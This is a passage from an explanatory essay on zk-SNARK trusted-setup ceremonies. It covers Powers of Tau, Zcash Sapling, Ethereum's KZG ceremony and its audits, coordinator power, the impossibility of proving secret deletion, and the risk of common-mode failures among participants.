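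Plain powers of tau fit this definition because updating each entry takes only one power of the new secret. Groth and colleagues also proved that pairing-based systems can't be updatable if their soundness relies on sums in the string such as g^(tau² + tau). To update a sum, participants need its separate terms, which would also let them cheat.

Their system was updatable and universal, but its string grew with the square of the maximum circuit size, so a limit of a million equations would mean roughly a trillion entries. *Sonic* (2019) needed a string that grew only in proportion to that size. *Marlin*, by Chiesa, Hu and colleagues (2019), made proving about ten times faster than in Sonic. In *PLONK*, Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019) wrote that universal, updatable strings remove one of the main obstacles to deploying SNARKs.

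All three systems need only phase 1. They describe the circuit with polynomials, and anyone can commit to these using the finished powers of tau. The commitments contain no new secret, so a verifier who doubts them can simply recompute them. The cost is a longer proof, as Wang and colleagues' comparison shows:

| System | Group elements per proof | Additional numbers per proof | Phase 2 for each circuit? |
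|---|---|---|---|
| Groth (2016) | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| PLONK | 7 | 7 | No |
| Marlin | 13 | 8 | No |
| Sonic | 20 | 16 | No |

A phase 1 ceremony never has to close, so a project that distrusts everyone who has contributed so far can add its own secret and build on the result. Perpetual Powers of Tau has run since 2019 and had 85 contributors by January 2025, according to PSE's *Retrospective* (2025). The ethereum.org page *Perpetual Powers of Tau* gives the ceremony's limit as 2²⁸ (about 268 million) equations per circuit.

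Projects that use such a ceremony copy its parameters at some point, and later contributions don't change that copy. More than a dozen of the projects in Wang and colleagues' survey made their copies just after the 54th contribution. If the first 54 contributors all colluded, an honest 55th contributor doesn't protect those projects in phase 1.

### Does the last participant have too much influence?

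Sprout's participants committed to their secrets in advance so that the last one couldn't choose his after seeing the others' work. Powers of Tau has no such step. A last participant who receives 2, 8, 6 can try all ten secrets and discover that 4, 8 and 10 make the second entry smaller than 5. In a large group he can't pick the exact result, but he can try about a thousand secrets and keep one that sets ten chosen bits of the string to zero. He doesn't learn tau this way, but the string is no longer uniformly random, which the usual definitions of a secure joint computation don't allow.

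Bowe, Gabizon and Miers dealt with this by adding a random beacon, a public source of random numbers that nobody can predict before a set time. After the last participant's turn, the coordinator updates the string once more, using the beacon's output as the secret. Anyone can check this step by repeating it, because the output is public.

For the same reason, the beacon adds no secrecy. If all the participants pool their secrets, they can multiply them together with the beacon's published number to get tau. Wang and colleagues' claim that a secure beacon protects the protocol even if all the participants are malicious therefore can't be right.

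According to Bottinelli, the organisers of Zcash's Sapling ceremony chose a future Bitcoin block and applied a hash function to its hash 2⁴² times. Each of these roughly 4.4 trillion steps needs the result of the previous one. At ten million steps a second, the calculation takes five days, so a miner who found a block couldn't learn the final result in time to decide whether to discard the block and try for a better number. Kohlweiss and colleagues object to beacons that simply hash a recent block, because miners can influence the result. They add that more secure beacons need either a complex setup ceremony of their own or specialised hardware.

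Kohlweiss and colleagues also proved that the beacon is unnecessary. The argument for KZG commitments suggests why, since it works for any k that the colluders know, even one they chose after seeing everyone else's contributions. Groth's system has several secrets and divides by one of them, which makes the proof much harder. Kohlweiss and colleagues dropped the requirement that the string be uniformly random and required only that an attacker can't use its bias to forge proofs. Their result also covers earlier ceremonies with a doubtful beacon, because the beacon can count as one more dishonest participant.

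The proof assumes that attackers can make new group elements only by combining ones they have already seen, and that the hash function is perfectly random. A cleverer attacker might not be bound by these assumptions. But dropping the beacon adds little reliance on such idealisations, since according to Kohlweiss and colleagues, nobody had proved Groth's system itself secure without an assumption like the first.

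### Powers of Tau and Sapling

The first Powers of Tau ceremony ran from November 2017 to April 2018. The Zcash Foundation hosted it, and Bowe and later Jason Davies, a member of the Zcash community, coordinated it. Anyone could ask for a turn on a mailing list or privately. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony*, the coordinators' final report, signed with their user names (ebfull and jasondavies, 2018), records 87 contributions. The result supports circuits of up to 2²¹ multiplications, or about two million.

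By Wang and colleagues' figures, each contribution took about two and a half hours, so all 87 took roughly nine days of computing, spread over five months. Participants still had to take turns. Pruden and Matlala describe a later improvement that divides the string into segments so that several people can work at once. The company Celo used it for a ceremony called Plumo.

Sapling, Zcash's second shielded pool, uses Groth's system and therefore needed a phase 2. The Zcash company announced it in May 2018 and accepted contributions until early August. Wang and colleagues count 91 contributions, each taking about 40 minutes.

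Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* acknowledges that Sprout's participants had not taken a wide variety of individual precautions, because any interruption could have ruined the ceremony. Participants in Powers of Tau had more freedom. Andrew Miller, who had taken the first turn in 2016, and Ryan Pierce took radioactive material up in a plane and used it to seed their random number generator. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an account of the contribution its author made with Amber Baldet, says a Fortune journalist watched part of the process.

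The choice of software probably mattered more than the flight. Filippo Valsorda wrote an independent version of the program in another programming language, Go, and several participants used it instead of the organisers' code. If a flaw in the organisers' program had leaked every secret that passed through it, those participants could still have protected the string. In Sprout, all six people ran the same disc, so a similar flaw could have leaked all their secrets.

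Sapling's soundness requires at least one honest participant among the 87 in phase 1 and at least one among the 91 in phase 2. They can be different people.

### How to contribute

A person who wants to take part in a ceremony of this kind goes through seven steps.

1. Download the latest string. This was about a gigabyte in the first Powers of Tau ceremony. Perpetual Powers of Tau has files of around 100 gigabytes, so PSE expects contributors to be able to set up a large enough server. If they rent one, its owner may be able to read the secret from memory.
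2. Verify the string with the pairing checks. Wang and colleagues note that the coordinator usually does this and that participants don't have to. Anyone who skips it may spend hours updating a string that a verifier later rejects.
3. Pick a random secret. The computer's own random number generator normally supplies it, and some participants mix in randomness from another source.
4. Update the string. The program raises every entry to the right power and produces the public key and the proof of knowledge.
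5. Send the result to the coordinator and publish its hash somewhere that the coordinator doesn't control, such as a personal website. Organisers encourage participants to add a description of what they did.
6. Erase the secret, which usually means at least switching off the machine. Some people also destroy it.
7. When the ceremony is over, run the verification program on the public transcript and look for the published hash in its output.

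The last step is easy to neglect, but without it a contributor can't know whether the coordinator used their work. A contributor who trusts their own update only needs to verify the final string and the links from that update to the end. This is enough because, in Kohlweiss and colleagues' proof, the chain of contributions can start from any string as long as an honest update follows.

### What contributors know and later users must assume

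Someone who completed these steps and kept their secret safe can conclude that nobody knows tau, even if every other participant colluded. They still rely on their own computer and software, and on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. If they contributed only to phase 1, they also rely on someone else being honest in phase 2.

Participants don't have to trust the coordinator's calculations, because anyone can recompute them from the transcript (Bingol, *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters*). But a coordinator can refuse or omit a contribution, and the would-be participant can only complain. To remove this power, Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues designed a ceremony run by a program on a blockchain instead of a coordinator (*Powers-of-Tau to the People*, 2022).

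A user who did not take part has to assume that at least one contributor in each phase was honest. The transcript can show that each contribution built on the one before and that its contributor knew the secret behind it, but not that anyone erased a secret or that 87 contributions came from 87 independent people.

Even the part that users can check depends on someone checking it. Wang and colleagues found that many projects had not kept the intermediate files, and some had not even kept the final string. Verification with the original method was also slow. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) cites the designers' figure of 55 minutes to verify one update of a string for 2²¹ multiplications. At that speed, verifying 87 updates would take about 80 hours. The designers expected the coordinator and interested outsiders to verify updates, not ordinary users.

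Baghery disagrees and argues that either every user or every participant needs to verify the final string. Checks by only a few participants aren't enough, because the string must include the honest participant's contribution and nobody knows which participant is honest. Baghery also offers a much faster verification method that checks many equations together.

A user who doubts the setup of a running system cannot repair it by adding their own secret. Everyone on the Zcash network checks Sapling proofs against the same fixed parameters, so a proof made with privately updated parameters would fail. The whole network would have to adopt the new parameters, and even that would not remove any coins someone had already forged with the old ones.

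## What did 141,416 contributions buy Ethereum?

Ethereum's developers invited users to contribute secrets before fixing the network's parameters. The KZG ceremony ran for 208 days, from 13 January to 8 August 2023. The Ethereum Foundation counted 141,416 contributions, about one every two minutes, which made the ceremony the largest setup of its kind at the time.

### What the parameters protect

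Many people use Ethereum through layer-2 networks, which process transactions elsewhere and publish the data on Ethereum so that others can check it. Publishing was expensive, so the EIP-4844 upgrade introduced blobs, a cheaper form of storage that lasts only a few weeks. A blob holds 4,096 numbers, which Ethereum treats as points on a polynomial. Each blob comes with a KZG commitment, which a program on the blockchain can use to check that a claimed value belongs to the blob without reading the rest.

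Someone who knew tau could prove false values, and a layer-2 network might then act on data that nobody had published. Unlike a forged Zcash payment, which can't be detected, this forgery could be discovered by anyone who still had the whole blob and recomputed the value. But by then the network might already have paid out money.

Ethereum's *kzg ceremony specs* define four strings, with 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 entries, to cover EIP-4844 and a larger upgrade planned for later. Each also has 65 entries in the second of the pairing's two groups. All four are much shorter than the Perpetual Powers of Tau string, but a longer string isn't always better. With n entries, people can commit only to polynomials of degree below n, and Nikolaenko and Ragsdale explain in *On-Chain Trusted Setup Ceremony* that data-availability sampling depends on this limit. A node checks a few random points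 of a blob instead of downloading all of it, and any n points are enough to reconstruct a polynomial of degree below n.

This is also a good reason for the rule that contributors use a different secret for each string. If all four strings encoded the same tau, anyone could use the higher powers from the longest one to exceed the limit of the shortest.

Ethereum's nodes have used sampling since an upgrade in December 2025, and in late 2026 blobs still depend on the ceremony's parameters. *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Basis Desk, 2026) reports that the Foundation plans to replace elliptic curves with hash-based cryptography in blobs, accounts and the consensus protocol, to guard against quantum computers and AI-assisted attacks. On 25 November, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reported that researchers had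 chosen the hash function. By 3 December, developers of several blockchains were outlining timetables for such changes, according to *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026). Commitments built from hash functions need no setup secret, so new blobs would no longer rely on the ceremony.

### From sign-in to receipt

The Foundation ran the coordinator, a server called the sequencer, and also hosted a web page through which people could contribute. A contribution through that page went like this:

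| Step | What happened | What the contributor had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open the page | The browser loaded the contribution program | The site was genuine and its code did not leak secrets |
| Sign in | The contributor used an Ethereum address or a GitHub account and received a session code | The sequencer would admit them, and nobody would steal the code |
| Make the secrets | The browser generated a random secret for each string | The computer's random number generator worked |
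| Wait in the lobby | The browser asked repeatedly whether it could start | The sequencer gave out turns fairly |
| Update the strings | The browser downloaded the latest strings, applied the secrets and uploaded the result | The browser kept the secrets private and erased them |
| Get a receipt | The sequencer checked the update and confirmed it | The update would stay in the public record, which the contributor could check later |

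Ethereum addresses accounted for 132,021 contributions (93.4%) and GitHub accounts for 9,395 (6.6%). To discourage spam, the organisers at first accepted only addresses that had sent at least 3 transactions before the ceremony. They raised the minimum to 128 when public contributions reopened on 16 April, then halved it four times, to 8, by the end of June. GitHub users needed an account with some activity from before August 2022, according to Hagopian's *Ethereum EIP-4844 Powers of Tau ceremony client*, the manual for a program people could use instead of the web page. Each account could contribute once.

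The next turn went to a random person in the lobby rather than in order of arrival. If 1,000 people were always waiting, a given person would have a 37% chance of still waiting after 1,000 turns, which would take about a day and a half. Another program, *eth-kzg-ceremony-alt*, tried for a turn every 30 seconds by default.

Wang and colleagues put each turn at three minutes, and Hagopian's program needed about three seconds of computing on a modern desktop. The small strings made mass participation possible by keeping turns short. At two and a half hours each, as in the first Powers of Tau ceremony, 141,416 turns would have taken 40 years.

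A contributor could check most of the sequencer's work afterwards, but not whether the web page had sent their secrets somewhere, because the resulting strings would have looked the same either way. A cautious contributor could run one of the separate programs instead, or load an audited copy of the page from IPFS, a file-sharing network that identifies each file by its hash, so that the Foundation couldn't swap the code unnoticed.

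### The audits and the transcript

Two security firms examined the software before the launch. SECBIT Labs looked at the cryptography in August 2022, and Sigma Prime then reviewed the sequencer and the web page. Sigma Prime's *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023) lists 15 findings, one of them critical.

The critical flaw let an attacker contribute a secret of zero, which would wipe out everyone else's contribution. The sequencer was supposed to reject a zero secret by comparing the contributor's public key with the standard encoding of zero. But it ignored errors from the library that decoded keys, and the library returned zero by default for some invalid keys. An attacker could send a key of 96 zero bytes, pass the comparison and make the strings useless. Anyone who checked the strings properly could have noticed, but all later contributions would have been wasted. The developers fixed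 the flaw before the ceremony opened.

Sigma Prime also found that the sequencer accepted session codes over an unencrypted connection, so an eavesdropper could have copied a code and contributed in its owner's place. The developers added encryption. Of the 15 findings, only a minor one about inconsistent handling of unusual values remained open in the firm's report.

The Ethereum Foundation published the final transcript, a 242-megabyte file, on GitHub and IPFS with its hash. Saving all four strings after every contribution would have taken about a terabyte. Instead, the transcript keeps only the second entry of each updated string and the contributor's public keys. A verifier can use these to check every link with the pairing check from the previous section, and then check that the final strings are proper rows of powers. Contributors could sign their public keys with their Ethereum address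 to show who had sent them.

Anyone could verify the transcript without an account, even while the ceremony was running. In one example Hagopian gives, his program verified it in 13 seconds. Ethereum thus avoided the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in other projects' records.

### What a satellite adds to a browser click

From 1 to 16 April 2023, the organisers closed the ceremony to ordinary contributions and gave longer turns to people with unusual plans. They accepted 14 of these special contributions, including some that involved a dog's dinner, a marble machine or an evening of Belgian beer. The contributors' precautions address different ways an ordinary contribution could fail.

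A secret is harder to steal from an isolated computer. The Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Ceremony Special Contributions* (2023) mentions machines that never connect to a network and that their owners destroy afterwards. The company Cryptosat used a satellite, Crypto2. Cointelegraph reported that the satellite circled the Earth every 90 minutes at a height of 550 kilometres, where an intruder could hardly reach it. But a satellite takes instructions from its operator, so outsiders had to trust Cryptosat's account of what Crypto2 did.

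Randomness from unusual sources protects against a faulty random number generator, provided at least part of the data stays secret. Participants collected data from a self-driving car, lightning, street noise in Sydney and a chemical explosion. A publicly filmed dice roll adds nothing if viewers can read the dice. Hagopian's program therefore mixed outside data with the computer's own random numbers, so an attacker would need both. It also offered to mix in numbers from drand, a public randomness beacon, but these couldn't protect a contribution if the computer's generator had failed, because an attacker could look them up.

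Independently written software guards against a flaw in the standard program. Two special contributions came with new programs, one in JavaScript and one for iPhones. The Ethereum Foundation offered grants of up to $10,000 for a full implementation, according to its *KZG Summoning Ceremony Timeline*. Its *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* even encouraged people to write their own elliptic-curve arithmetic, since the sequencer would reject a wrong result.

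The ceremony's implementations were less varied than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues count ten and call the ceremony a model in this respect, but four of the seven command-line programs on the Foundation's list used the same cryptographic library, blst. Cryptosat, which used a satellite, and KZGamer, which used a dice tower, both ran Hagopian's program. If that program had leaked its secrets, neither the satellite nor the dice would have protected their contributions.

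Public documentation and large groups of witnesses make it less likely that one organisation invented all the contributors, though they don't make the secret any safer. Another contribution through the web page adds a fresh secret but no documentation or witnesses.

### Which benefits grow with numbers?

More contributors raise the chance that at least one was honest, but most of the gain comes early. Suppose each contributor independently had only a 2% chance of meeting all the conditions for honesty. The chance that everyone failed would be 13% with 100 contributors and less than 1 in 500 million with 1,000. On that assumption, the other 140,000 contributions made no practical difference. The remaining danger is a flaw that affects many contributors at once, and adding more people who use the same web page does little to reduce it.

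The count also overstates how many people took part. The Foundation found that many contributions came from linked addresses with a single owner. It warned projects not to treat the list as a record of unique people when giving away tokens. Some people may have contributed repeatedly in the hope of receiving such tokens. The Foundation notes that these contributions still added randomness and did not harm the result.

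A careful contributor doesn't need anyone else to be honest, and would have been just as safe in a ceremony of ten people. This benefit depends on the ceremony being open, and a larger total only means that more people have it. Nobody who started using Ethereum after 8 August 2023 could get it. Contributors who used the hosted page got a weaker form of it than those who wrote their own program, because they relied on the Foundation's code.

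Public legitimacy is the benefit that grows most clearly with the number of contributions. The organisers described the ceremony as a public ritual and wrote that its credibility would depend on many contributions made in different ways. PSE, which built the web page, wanted taking part to feel like a sacred ritual rather than collective mathematics. Sprout's critics could complain that everyone had to trust six people the founder had chosen, but that complaint has little force against Ethereum's ceremony, because the critics could have taken part themselves.

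But legitimacy depends on what people believe, and the number of contributions can make them too confident. Ethereum's 141,416 contributions sound more than a thousand times safer than the 87 in the first Powers of Tau ceremony. A sceptic has better reason to rely on a few contributors who wrote their own software, used separate machines and had no ties to the organisers than on a large total.

### The power to delay or exclude

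The sequencer couldn't replace the strings unnoticed, but its operator decided who contributed and when. The software blacklisted accounts that logged in or asked for a turn too often. Some honest users were blacklisted too, and the organisers cleared the list four times. From 13 March to 16 April, no new member of the public could join, first because the organisers were emptying the lobby and then because of the special contributions.

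Sigma Prime's task included checking that the sequencer didn't censor anyone by accident. A code review can't rule out deliberate censorship, because an operator can block an account or run a different program. Participants, by contrast, had little power to delay the ceremony. Wang and colleagues note that coordinators set a time limit for each turn, so someone who stops responding loses their place.

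A hostile operator who wanted to learn tau would have had to keep out every honest contributor without knowing which strangers were honest. Exclusion is therefore a less useful attack when many people apply. In a ceremony with ten applicants, an operator might need to turn away only two or three people to be left with only accomplices. With tens of thousands, admitting one honest person by mistake would ruin the plan, and rejected people would complain in public. Anyone shut out still loses the chance to protect the string themselves, however many others get in.

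### A ceremony without a coordinator

Wang and colleagues found that every ceremony in their survey relied on a coordinator. Nikolaenko and colleagues showed in 2022 how to replace the coordinator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract stores the current string. A contributor submits an updated string and a proof, and the contract runs the usual checks before accepting the update. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can contribute, without signing in or asking an organiser.

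The fee is the main obstacle. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas and charges for each unit. Nikolaenko and Ragsdale estimated that an update would cost about $7 for a string with 8 powers of tau and $400 for one with 1,024. The longer string takes up 64 kilobytes, the most the blockchain could handle in their design. By their formula, one update to the shortest string in the KZG ceremony would have used about 68 million gas, more than twice what fit in an Ethereum block at the time. At their prices, it would have cost roughly $1,500, so 141,416 updates would have cost more than $200 million.

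Their contract also worked only with the BN254 curve, because Ethereum didn't add built-in operations for BLS12-381, the curve that blobs use, until 2025. Nikolaenko and Ragsdale advised people to treat the code as an experiment until someone had audited it.

*Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) reduced the cost by leaving out the most expensive check, which is whether the new string is well formed. The contract still verifies that the contributor knows the secret. Anyone who finds an error in the string can submit a short proof of it, and the contract goes back to the last valid string. This allows strings of up to 32,768 powers, the same length as the longest one in the KZG ceremony.

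An operator can also collect many contributions and submit them as one update, so the contributors share the fee. Anyone can be an operator, so a person whom one operator refuses can go to another or become one. However, the design needs at least one person to check each new string and report errors in time.

Even with a smart contract, contributors can delay one another, because an update is valid only for the string it was built on. If two people submit updates to the same string, one has to start again, so an attacker who kept paying to go first could hold up everyone else. The fee makes this expensive, but it also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. Ethereum's web page was free to use, but contributors had to accept the Foundation as gatekeeper.

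## Can a participant prove that a secret was deleted?

No message that a participant sends can prove that they erased their secret. *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) considers a protocol that tells party A to pick a random string r, give it to party B and then erase it. The paper asks whether B can be certain that A no longer knows r, and whether A can convince anyone else. Neither is possible with ordinary computers.

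### Why the messages can't reveal a copy

In the small-group example, the participant whose secret was 7 receives 2, 16, 9, publishes 2, 18, 8 with her public key and her proof of knowledge, and erases the 7. If she wrote the 7 on a piece of paper first and otherwise did exactly the same, all her messages would be the same. A test that uses only the messages must therefore give the same result in both cases, so if it accepts everyone who erases their secret, it also accepts everyone who keeps a copy.

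A verifier can't confirm deletion by questioning the participant afterward, because a participant who kept a copy of the secret can answer as someone without it would. Ceremonies use proofs of knowledge, in which a participant shows that she knows a number by doing something that people who don't know it can't do. There is no matching proof that she doesn't know the number, because someone who knows it can still fail at the task.

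The argument has two premises. The first is that people can copy information without leaving a trace. Goyal and Raizes (2025), in *Proofs of No Intrusion*, give the same reason why nobody can rule out that a hacker has stolen ordinary data. The second is that the verifier doesn't control the participant's hardware. Canetti and colleagues point out that even if a program is protected against changes, its owner can attach a device that copies every memory location the program uses. Copies also arise without bad intent, for example when an operating system takes snapshots of memory to recover from errors.

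A film of a burning computer does not change either premise. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encrypted data to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key has clearly given up its contents, but someone who returns a disc, or burns a computer as Todd did in 2016, may have another copy of the data. CoinDesk argued that such displays can still deter attackers, much as a military parade does.

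### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. The chip can also sign a report on which program it loaded, which is called attestation. *Trusted setup with Intel SGX?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes running a setup inside SGX, Intel's version. A public program would generate the secret, compute the parameters and erase the secret. Anyone could then check the signed report and read the program to see that it never outputs the secret.

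This takes away some of the owner's control over the machine, so it offers evidence of deletion. But according to the proposal itself, Intel might collude with users or manipulate the chip's random numbers. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, write that AMD's equivalent "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". They also stress that attestation identifies the program without showing that it is correct. If the program has a bug that leaves the secret in an unprotected file, the attestation report will still be valid.

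These designs assume that whoever physically holds the machine won't attack it, but in a ceremony that person is usually the participant whose honesty is in doubt. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two practical attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker inserts a device between the memory modules and their sockets. The attacks can extract secrets because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way.

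On Intel's chips, an attacker can extract the key that signs the reports. A participant with that key could make their contribution on an ordinary laptop, keep the secret, and sign a false report that a secure chip had run the approved program. Reports from before 2025 are also less trustworthy, because a chip's owner could have used the same attacks before anyone published them.

Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. An older line of Intel chips resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Sakurai instead proposes that an organisation, such as a cloud company, sign a certificate for each chip it manages. A verifier can then confirm in about 5 milliseconds that a report came from a machine managed by that organisation.

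A participant could rent such a machine and show that they had no physical access to it. Outsiders would then have to trust the chip maker, the cloud company and the program instead of the participant, which is worthwhile if the participant is a stranger. A ceremony also loses nothing by including a few attested contributions among the ordinary ones.

### Filling the memory with random data

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed a way to check remotely that a small device, such as a sensor, has wiped its memory. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device can store. After the last bit arrives, the device has to send all of them back.

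Suppose the device has room for a million bits and tries to keep a 250-bit secret. It can store only 999,750 of the random bits and has to guess the other 250, so its chance of passing is 1 in 2²⁵⁰. More computing power doesn't improve these odds.

The method works only if the verifier knows the size of the device's memory, nobody has modified the hardware, and the device can't contact anyone else during the test. If it could, a helper could store the random bits and return them on request. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), all software-based protocols up to 2019 required this isolation.

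*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) replaced the assumption that the device is isolated with the weaker assumption that any helper is far away. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues found that the 2019 protocol did not account for an attack in which the device discards data that later questions can no longer reach. In their protocols, the verifier asks for random blocks of memory and times each answer, because a distant helper would reply too late.

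To avoid sending so much data, two of these protocols have the device compute the data that fills its memory from a short seed. At least one of them guarantees only that all but a small proportion of the memory is erased. That may be enough to remove malware, but a setup secret is only about 32 bytes, so even a millionth of a gigabyte left unerased could hold 30 of them.

An ordinary ceremony can't meet the conditions, because a participant can plug in another drive or write the number down. Timing the answers can show that one device is clean, but a ceremony needs every copy to be gone. A participant who emailed the secret to a friend an hour earlier can still wipe the laptop and pass the test. To prevent this, the verifier would have to supply the device and seal it off before the device generated the secret, and everyone else would then have to trust the verifier.

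Even wiping every device the participant owns might not be enough. Canetti and colleagues describe a party that should pick r at random but instead picks another number s and computes r from it. Similarly, a participant could derive their secret from a memorised passphrase, let someone erase all their computers, and compute the secret again the next day. A proof of deletion must therefore also show how the secret was made. A memory test can't show this, but attested hardware can, because its report covers the program that picks the number.

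### Quantum deletion

It is generally impossible to copy an unknown quantum state, so the premise that data can be copied doesn't hold for quantum data. Broadbent and Islam used this to build an encryption scheme that lets the receiver of a message prove they have deleted it.

The sender encodes random bits in quantum particles, or qubits, using one of two settings for each. Measuring a qubit in the setting used to encode it gives the bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender masks the message with the bits encoded in setting 1 and keeps the choice of settings secret. To delete the message, the receiver measures every qubit in setting 2 and sends back the results. The sender then checks the results for the qubits that were encoded in setting 2.

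The receiver doesn't know which qubits mask the message, so they can't exclude those from the deletion. If they measure everything in setting 1 to save the message, each checked result is right only half the time, so they pass 20 checks about once in a million attempts. After an honest deletion, the message stays hidden even if the receiver later gets the key. The equipment only has to prepare and measure single qubits, which Broadbent and Islam consider feasible with current technology.

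The receiver must not get the key before deleting the message, because someone with both the key and the quantum data could read the message without disturbing the data and then delete the message convincingly. A ceremony participant is in a similar position from the start, because they have to use the secret to update the string.

A quantum computer wouldn't help the participant. Suppose it held the secret as a superposition, a combination of many possible values at once. Publishing the updated string would end the superposition, because only one secret turns the old string into the new one. The computer would then hold a single ordinary number, which its owner could copy. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) builds its quantum data with functions that send two inputs to the same output, so a superposition of two values survives when the output becomes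 public. The powers of g don't allow this, because different secrets give different powers.

Quantum deletion has improved quickly. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) extended it to public-key encryption, with a guarantee that holds after deletion even against unlimited computing power. Kalai and Raizes designed a protocol in which a client with a classical computer uploads data to a quantum server, and anyone can check the server's certificate of deletion. They think the guarantee against unlimited computing power is probably impossible in this setting, because the classical messages used for the upload determine the quantum state and nobody can delete those messages. A published reference string determines tau in the same way.

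Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, reduced the number of qubits needed. Earlier schemes with the strongest guarantee needed more qubits per bit as the desired security level rose, unless they relied on an idealised hash function. At a typical level of 128, a million-bit message took on the order of 100 million qubits. The new schemes can use little more than a million.

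These advances help people who store data on someone else's computer, but they don't help a ceremony, because the certificate covers only what the receiver had, and the person who created the data may still know it. *Secret Sharing with Publicly Verifiable Deletion*, by Katz and Sela, comes closest, since it lets the holders of shares in a secret prove to everyone that they deleted them. But a dealer creates the shares, and the scheme doesn't prove that the dealer deleted anything. *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Certified Deletion*, by Abbaszadeh and Katz, certifies the deletion of a quantum proof that someone received, not of the secret behind a setup.

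### What the participant knows and others don't

A participant who made no copy of the secret can't prove that to anyone else, because someone who kept a copy could give the same account. The participant's own certainty is also limited, since they rarely know everything their software did, as Todd later admitted about his own software.

By contrast, people can discover that a secret still exists. If someone reveals the number 7, anyone can compute 2⁷ = 13 and see that it matches the participant's public key. This proves that the secret survived, but not whether the participant kept it or a thief copied it. If nobody reveals the number, outsiders can't tell whether it was deleted, because a careful participant who kept it would also stay silent.

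A forged proof is weaker evidence about any one participant. Even if the public could detect the forgery, the forger might have collected every participant's secret, computed tau from the string, or exploited a flaw in the proof system. The forgery would cast suspicion on all the participants without identifying a culprit.

A kept secret does no harm by itself. If all 87 participants in the first Powers of Tau ceremony had kept their secrets but never shared them, nobody would know tau. But the secrets could be brought together later, through a deal, a series of thefts or a court order. A participant who keeps their secret therefore has to protect it for as long as anyone relies on the string, which may be decades, instead of the few hours needed if they erase it.

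### What reputation and penalties can do

*Secure Computation with Honest-Looking Parties* (Canetti and Ostrovsky, 1999) warns that even an "honest" party may break the rules if nobody can tell its behaviour from honest behaviour. A penalty for failing to erase a secret is therefore weak, because the failure usually can't be detected. Selling or using the secret is riskier, since a buyer may talk and a well-known participant would lose their reputation. Reputation is therefore better evidence that participants won't collude than that they erased anything. It helps most when the participants are rivals who would gain from exposing one another.

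Deposits could strengthen this effect. A ceremony could hold money from each participant and pay it to anyone who reveals that participant's secret. Conspirators would hesitate to share their secrets, since any of them could claim the others' deposits. But someone who keeps a secret and never reveals it would lose nothing. Conspirators could also combine their secrets in a joint computation that hides each secret from the other conspirators, as the ceremony itself does. The deposits would also have to stay locked for as long as the string was in use.

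Todd went further in his talk, saying that he might now choose a single-party setup and openly call it trusted, because the computers and operating systems behind a joint ceremony are not yet good enough. This would be more candid than a ceremony that claims to need no trust, but it would give up the protection that other participants provide.

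## When do many participants fail together?

Participants can't prove that they erased their secrets, so users of a reference string rely on there being several participants. Pruden and Matlala give the usual argument that if a ceremony has many independent participants, the chance that all of them are dishonest becomes negligible. Two participants are independent if learning that one failed doesn't change the chance that the other did.

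A participant fails if they miss at least one of the four conditions for honesty. If each of n participants fails independently with probability p, the chance that they all fail is p^n. With p = 10% and n = 6, this is one in a million.

Now add a chance c that a single event, such as a flaw in a program everyone uses, spoils every contribution at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety. In a ceremony, either the shared event happens and everyone fails, or it doesn't and each participant has to fail separately. The total risk is

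c + (1 − c) · p^n

| Participants | Risk if independent (p = 10%) | Risk with a shared cause (c = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |
| 141,416 | practically zero | 1% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody can determine p or c from a transcript and real participants differ from one another. But the risk can't fall below c, whatever the inputs. In this example, reducing c from 1% to 0.5% cuts the six-person ceremony's risk by about half, while adding 141,410 people makes almost no difference.

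The formula also understates the danger of a shared cause, such as a sabotaged program, which can send six participants' secrets to the same person. If the six failed for unrelated reasons, someone would still have to collect their secrets.

### What participants can share

Two common precautions are reproducible builds, which let anyone check a program against its public source code, and independent clients, which people write separately from the organisers' version. Neither covers every shared cause:

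| Shared cause | Do reproducible builds help? | Do independent clients help? |
|---|---|---|
| Client code | They expose a program that differs from its public source, but not a mistake in that source | Yes, if they don't rely on the same libraries |
| Compiler | No, if everyone rebuilds with the same bad compiler | Yes, if they use different compilers |
| Browser | No | Yes, if they run outside the browser |
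| Random number generator | No, if the flaw is in the operating system | Only if they also get randomness elsewhere |
| Hardware | No | No |
| Employer that tells staff to keep their secrets | No | No |
| Legal order to several people in one country | No | No |

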